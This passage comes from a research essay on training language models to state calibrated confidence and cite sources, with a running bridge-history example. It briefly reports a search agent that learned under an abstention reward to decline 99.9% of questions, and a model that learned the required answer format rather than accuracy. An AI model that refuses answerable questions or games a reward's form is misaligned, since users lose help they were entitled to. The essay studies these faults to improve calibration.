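RLCR doesn't tell the model how to judge its evidence. Liu and colleagues found that overconfidence was worst when passages contradicted each other, and for NOVA they wrote three rules for judging passages. The model should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should answer from parametric memory. If passages contradict each other, it should base both its answer and its confidence on parametric memory.

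To teach these rules, they gave each model HotpotQA questions with three passages, in one of three mixtures: a good passage with at least one contradicting it, a good passage with unhelpful ones, or only unhelpful ones. The model wrote several responses to each question. In each, it judged every passage and whether the group pointed to one answer, then gave its answer and confidence. Filters kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, and the software chose the one with the best Brier score for each question. About 2,000 examples remained for fine-tuning, all written by the model.

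The table gives ECE averaged over four models and four datasets.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.405 |
| Prompt containing the rules | 0.350 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence only | 0.406 |
| NOVA | 0.296 |

The paper reports a 10.9 percent gain over the plain prompt, but this is a drop of 0.109 in expected calibration error (ECE), or about 27 percent of the original error. Just putting the rules in the prompt produced half of that gain. Fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence scores without the judgments about passages produced no gain, so those judgments seem to matter. With passages from an ordinary retriever, average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Accuracy held steady or improved for three of the four models.

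The rule for contradictory passages is hard to defend in general. Liu and colleagues justify it by saying that a model can't reliably determine which passage is true, but a model can often do better than guess. For our bridge, a city archive deserves more trust than a travel blog, yet a model that followed the rule would set both aside and rely on what it learned in training. The rule would also hurt a company that had corrected its refund policy but left an old copy in the collection, because the model would set aside both versions and answer from memory, with no source to cite.

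The experiments favor the rule more than such cases would, because a language model wrote the contradictory passages and the questions concern facts that a model could have learned from Wikipedia. The researchers checked each rule separately by using NOVA's responses only for the questions that the rule covers, and ECE fell each time. This shows that training helped when passages conflicted, but falling back on memory may not be the reason, since learning to lower confidence in a conflict could have the same effect. I would keep the part of the rule that lowers confidence and have the model weigh the sources instead of discarding them.

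### Paying for "I don't know"

Some developers would rather the model abstain than answer with low confidence. The simplest reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $r$ for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is $p$, so the model should answer when $p > r$.

In practice, a fixed reward $r$ for abstaining is risky. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent on questions that it could answer only some of the time. With $r = 0.05$, the agent declined 99.9 percent of questions by the end of training, even though it got 49.3 percent right without the reward.

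GRPO probably contributed to this, because its scaling gives a small reward for abstaining the same effect as a large one when a group has no right answers. If a group has one abstention and 15 wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of 3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1.

Starting from an agent that had already learned to search from 5,000 worked examples prevented the collapse, but abstaining still cost a good deal of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the reward separately for each question:

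$$r = 1 - \hat{p}^{\,\gamma}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05, and $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. During training, the software also lowers $r$ when the agent abstains more than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less.

These are the results for the agents that started from worked examples, averaged over three benchmarks of questions that need several documents.

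| Reward for abstaining | Right, of all questions | Declined | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Set by question, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Set by question, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent gave about 23 fewer right answers and about 157 fewer wrong ones per thousand questions than the agent with no reward for abstaining. Most users would accept that trade. The agent also beat the one with a fixed reward of 0.2 on both accuracy and the share of answers that were right.

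However, the formula implies an unusual threshold, which is lower for questions the agent used to get right more often. Leaving aside the adjustments during training, an agent with $\gamma = 0.2$ should answer a question it used to get right 90 percent of the time whenever its current chance of being right is above 2 percent. For a question it used to get right 5 percent of the time, it needs a chance above 45 percent. If its chance hasn't changed, it should answer when that chance is above about 25 percent. This helps keep the agent searching, but a reader needs a threshold that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. After a failed search, a guess about an easy fact is as likely to mislead as a guess about a hard one.

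Other ways of teaching abstention are harder to control. Zhang and colleagues mixed unanswerable questions into 30 percent of the training data. An agent trained from scratch declined 52.2 percent of the test questions, while one that started from worked examples declined 1.8 percent. *BAPO* (2026), another reinforcement learning method for search agents, raised the share of correct answers among the questions it didn't decline by 11.8 percent relative to ordinary GRPO, but lowered accuracy by 2.2 percent. A fine-tuned agent in the same study declined so often that its accuracy was 27 points lower than that of a prompted agent.

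Abstention training is also a poor substitute for confidence training. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The model had learned from this reward only whether its chance of being correct was above or below 50 percent. If a model's stated confidence is well calibrated, a developer can choose the threshold for answering after training and set it higher for medical questions than for trivia.

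### One number for a whole answer

All these methods attach one number, or one refusal, to a short answer that a checker can mark right or wrong. A longer answer has no single outcome to predict. Suppose the model writes four sentences about our bridge. The sentences about the opening year and the comparison with the railway bridge are each 95 percent likely to be true, the one about building time and cost is 40 percent likely, and the one about the ferry is 90 percent likely. The average is 80 percent, but if the sentences are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 32 percent. A model could honestly state either number, but the reader couldn't tell from it that the sentence about building time and cost is the doubtful one.

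A reader also can't tell from the number which source is doubtful. A confidence of 60 percent could mean that the archive and the blog disagree, that the only passage is weak, or that the model isn't sure it read the passage correctly. The reader would respond differently to each of these.

Some of the methods produce text that could explain the stated confidence. RLCR models write an analysis of their doubts, but the reward scores only the confidence that follows, so a model could give the wrong reason for a well-calibrated number. NOVA's filters do check the judgment of each passage. After training, its two general-purpose models judged passages about 10 percent more accurately, and the two DeepSeek models about 5 percent. But those judgments cover whether a passage can answer the question, not which sentence of a longer answer depends on it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one score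 can't capture the separate errors in a long text, and Xuan and colleagues likewise leave long reports to future work.

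## Writing source and confidence into one answer

The doubts behind a stated confidence include whether the model misread its passage and whether the passage itself is wrong. Readers can check the first by opening the citation, but they need another source to check the second.

### Two doubts behind one number

Take the claim that our bridge took four years to build, which cites the travel blog. Suppose the probability is 0.95 that the blog really gives this figure for our bridge. If it does, the figure has a 0.80 chance of being true, and if it doesn't, a 0.30 chance. With $S$ for "the passage supports the claim" and $T$ for "the claim is true",

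$$P(T) = P(S)\,P(T \mid S) + P(\neg S)\,P(T \mid \neg S) = 0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.775.$$

Suppose instead that the claim cites the city archive, but the entry mentions only "the new bridge", which could be the railway bridge. The three probabilities might then be 0.75, 0.90 and 0.40, and the total is again 0.675 + 0.10 = 0.775.

Finding the figure in the blog can raise a reader's confidence only from 0.775 to 0.80, so the check is hardly worth making. Confidence can rise from 0.775 to 0.90 if the reader opens the archive and confirms that the entry is about our bridge. The answer should therefore tell readers whether the doubt is about the source's reliability or about whether the entry describes the right bridge.

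| Passage supports the claim | True if it does | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Very likely | The bridge opened in 1931 [1]. |
| Very likely | Less likely | According to a travel blog, construction took four years [2], but I found no official record of this. |
| Less likely | Very likely | Construction seems to have taken four years. The city archive gives that figure for "the new bridge", which could mean the railway bridge [1]. |
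| Less likely | Less likely | I couldn't establish how long construction took. A travel blog mentions four years but may mean the railway bridge [2]. |

Readers have to guess which kind of doubt a percentage describes. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, a reading that would discourage people from checking for themselves. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. With only eight participants, all under 30, the study can't show how common each reading is, but developers who display a percentage should at least explain what it measures.

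### Sources that conflict, age or copy one another

When sources disagree, an answer should give both values, name the sources, and make the preferred value clear. For a medical question in their later experiment, Warren and colleagues used the sentence "not all the sources I checked agree on this information". This alerts readers to a conflict but gives them no way to assess it. For the bridge, "1931 according to the city archive [1], though a travel blog gives 1932 [2]" takes about as many words and lets readers judge the sources for themselves.

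A source that was accurate when it was written can become outdated. Suppose a city web page from seven years ago gives the bridge toll as $2, and tolls have a 10 percent chance of changing each year. The page supports the claim, but the chance that the toll is still $2 is $0.9^7$, or 48 percent. The answer should give the date: "The toll was $2 seven years ago, according to the city's website, and may have changed." An answer about the year the bridge opened doesn't need this warning, because that year can't change.

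Copied sources make a claim look better supported than it is. We assumed earlier that the archive is right nine times in ten when it differs from a travel blog by a year, which gives odds of 9 to 1 for 1931. Suppose two more blogs give 1932, blogs are right 80 percent of the time, and one of the two years must be correct. If the new blogs are based on independent research, each divides the odds by four, and the chance of 1931 falls to 36 percent. If they copied the first blog, the chance stays at 90 percent. An answer could read: "Three travel sites give 1932 in nearly identical words, so they probably share a source."

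There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) sent 712 queries to each of four AI search engines, and responses with in-text citations had an average of nine. The citations were concentrated on some websites, with a Gini index of 0.68 (0 means every site is cited equally often, and values near 1 mean a few sites get nearly all the citations). Concentration doesn't measure copying, because one website can publish many independent reports and two websites can publish the same one. A developer can detect the crudest copying by looking for long runs of shared wording, then count the matching passages as one source.

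A claim from parametric memory has no passage to cite. Describing what the search found is safer than labeling the claim "from memory", because a model may not know where a claim came from. The larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested cited passages about as often for remembered facts as for facts they had read. A model could instead write, "I believe the bridge replaced a ferry, but none of the sources I found mentions it." A support check can verify the second half of that sentence.

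Put together, and with the newspaper report as passage 4, the bridge answer becomes:

> The bridge opened in 1931, according to the city archive [1] and a newspaper report on the ceremony [4], though a travel blog gives 1932 [2]. The blog also gives a construction time of four years [2], which I couldn't confirm. I believe the bridge replaced a ferry, but none of these sources mentions it.

### Whether hedges track confidence

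This wording helps only if the model hedges when it has reason to doubt, with phrases such as "probably" or "I believe". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses, and never declined to answer.

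Even when a model hedges, people disagree about what the words mean. Studies that Ulmer and colleagues review found that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 percent. A model's hedges could still be useful if it applied its own scale consistently, because a developer could then translate them into probabilities.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models and seven datasets in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. If 80 of 100 answers containing "fairly certain" were right, they took the phrase to mean 80 percent confidence for that model and dataset. They then applied these values to new questions and asked the models to state their confidence as percentages.

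| Measure of confidence | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Hedges, on new questions from the same dataset | 0.082 |
| Hedges, on other datasets | 0.177 |
| Stated percentages | 0.166 |

Hedges were better than percentages on familiar kinds of question but lost this advantage on unfamiliar ones. Even the ranking of hedges by accuracy changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Much of the change in what hedges meant probably comes from differences in difficulty, because answers with a given hedge were right more often on datasets where the model did better overall. A developer can therefore work out what a model's hedges mean on the system's own questions, but has to do this again when the questions change.

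This test compares hedges with the truth, whereas Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared them with the model's own confidence. They estimated that confidence by sampling repeatedly and measuring how rarely the samples contradicted a sentence. Using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets, they worked out the confidence level each hedge stood for. This value differed from the model's estimated confidence by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

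Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across datasets when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. Without that option, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. In these models, the difference between a plain statement and a hedged one is much more reliable than the difference between "probably" and "possibly". Readers should probably pay more attention to whether a statement is hedged than to which hedge it uses, and developers gain little by prompting for a finely graded vocabulary of hedges.

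### Training models to mark doubt

Developers can also train a model to flag uncertainty as it reasons. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to write a fixed marker in its reasoning whenever it is uncertain about a fact, so that software can run a search before the model answers. The reward for a right answer is 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and the reward for a wrong answer is −2 without the marker and 0 with it.

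If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $3.5p$ with the marker and $5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2$ without it, so the model should use the marker when $p$ is below 57 percent. The marker carries less information than a percentage, but it appears early enough to look something up.

Guo and colleagues report that silent factual errors, excluding those they attributed to ambiguity, fell from 48.5 to 4.3 percent of wrong answers. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0 to 58.7 percent, so about two in five still had none. Average accuracy rose from 17.7 to 28.5 percent, but the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required form also rose, from 58.9 to 99.9 percent. Among those responses, accuracy was roughly 30 percent before training and 29 percent after, so the model seems to have learned to answer in the required form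 rather than to get more answers right.

A method from June 2026 attaches confidence to each sentence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to write a confidence score after every sentence, then compare the scores with how consistently the model makes the same statements in other samples. Let $F$ be the share of sentences in which the two agree closely. The model also predicts its own $F$, and the accuracy of that prediction is

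$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2.$$

Suppose a four-sentence bridge answer has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and the consistency values are 0.95, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.30. If scores within 0.1 of the consistency values count as agreement, three of the four sentences agree and $F$ is 0.75. A model that predicted 0.75 gets $Z = 1$, and one that predicted 0.25 gets $Z = 0.75$. Training multiplies the agreement part of an answer's advantage by $1 + Z$ only if its agreement is above the group's average, so predicting $F$ accurately increases the advantage only when the scores are also good. Separate rewards cover correct answers and calibration against the truth.

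Another language model then replaces the scores with hedges suited to the text. Because this step is separate, a developer can change the style without repeating the training.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets. The table gives their measure of how well expressed confidence matches consistency, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
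|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning without the $Z$ factor | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With the $Z$ factor | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the $Z$ factor, scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, both with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. Accuracy also rose, from 31 to 41 percent for Llama and from 55 to 57 percent for Qwen. Human raters found the new hedges more natural than those of an earlier training method in 98 percent of comparisons.

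Agreement with consistency is a limited goal, however, because a model can make the same mistake in every sample. For Llama, the version without the $Z$ factor had the better Brier score against the truth, 0.20 versus 0.26. The method also does not account for sources.

I know of no method that trains or scores both source and confidence for each claim. DR Tulu and Ground-GRPO reward citations claim by claim but do not score how likely each claim is to be true. The RLCR reward scores confidence in the whole answer, and the June 2026 method's reward scores it sentence by sentence, but neither checks citations.

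A simple combination would have the model state two probabilities for each claim, $a$ that the passage supports it and $b$ that it is true. With $h$ and $o$ for the outcomes, coded 1 or 0, the penalty would be

$$(a - h)^2 + (b - o)^2.$$

For the claim about construction time, $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.775. If the blog gives the figure but the figure is false, the penalty is 0.60, nearly all from the second term, which would train the model to put less confidence in such blogs. If the figure is true but the blog doesn't give it, the penalty is 0.95, nearly all from the first term, which would train the model to read sources more accurately. As with the Brier score alone, the model would also need a reward for useful content.

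The main obstacle is the work of labeling. A judge model can supply $h$, with the errors already described, but for $o$ someone must determine whether each sentence is true. A developer could start with questions whose answers consist of several known facts.

### How often people open citations

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025, and about 95 percent said they verified answers at least some of the time. Records of what people do suggest that they check less than they say.

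*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google results pages with an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1 percent of visits. The researchers counted only the first three sources, so the true rate may be slightly higher. People clicked ordinary search results in 8 percent of visits to those pages, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

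The rate is understandably low for casual searches, but it stays fairly low when people have a reason to check. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Hover and click rates for references were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22 and 12 percent. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) found that 52 percent of survey respondents never or rarely clicked the sources in answers from their company's internal assistant.

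Citations may influence even people who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations at random, and the citations were either relevant, found by searching on the answer, or random, taken from someone else's question. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

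Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8 percent), where checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. When participants checked random citations, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking seems to remove the undeserved trust, though people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

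Sources can still improve judgment. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people relied less on wrong answers when they had sources. How a source is shown also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents were faster with the retrieved passage than with the full text, and about as accurate. With a model's explanation instead, they were also fast but missed more errors. For the bridge, showing the archive's sentence beside the claim would probably help readers check it more than a link to the archive would.

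### How readers respond to hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. When the AI expressed uncertainty, especially in the first person, participants were less likely to over-rely on it and got more questions right. This supports writing "I couldn't confirm this" rather than an impersonal label.

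Labels had much weaker effects in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. They showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half the answers were wrong. One, for example, advised watering a snake plant every day. Some had a confidence label, a percentage (85 or 30), source icons, or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so a low-confidence label lowered ratings about as little as an actual error did. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator made no significant difference to their trust. But participants only looked at a picture, couldn't open a source, had nothing at stake, and had not learned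 from experience whether the labels were reliable.

Showing uncertainty in more detail can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays at different levels of detail. Displaying uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Displaying it for relations within the answer reduced link clicking and web searches, and people reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. A confidence statement for every claim could have the same effect if readers treat it as a substitute for checking, so developers should record whether people open the sources as well as whether they like the display.

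### When qualification becomes tiresome

Many readers want only the year, and an answer that qualifies every sentence is slow to read. Preference data partly support this objection. The experts in the study by Hou and colleagues preferred fewer citations. In Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues found that voters' preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for simple factual questions as for questions overall. Hedging every sentence also removes the difference between plain and hedged statements, which is the signal that models give most reliably.

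These are good reasons to qualify selectively. Most well-supported claims need only a citation, and details can go in an expandable note, which Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred to a pop-up. Confident errors can also reduce trust over time, which a preference vote on a single answer doesn't measure. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they were wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged held up better. Warren and colleagues found a similar pattern for chatbots, although the effect was small.

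Developers' rules also ask models to qualify answers selectively. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' rewards for their uncertainty marker follow the same order. In the same document, OpenAI advises models to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has and to be skeptical of unreliable websites, but also treats needless caveats as a fault.

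By these standards, how much to qualify an answer depends on the reader's purpose. A tourist who asks when the bridge opened doesn't need to know that the blog gives the date as 1932, but someone ordering a commemorative plaque does.
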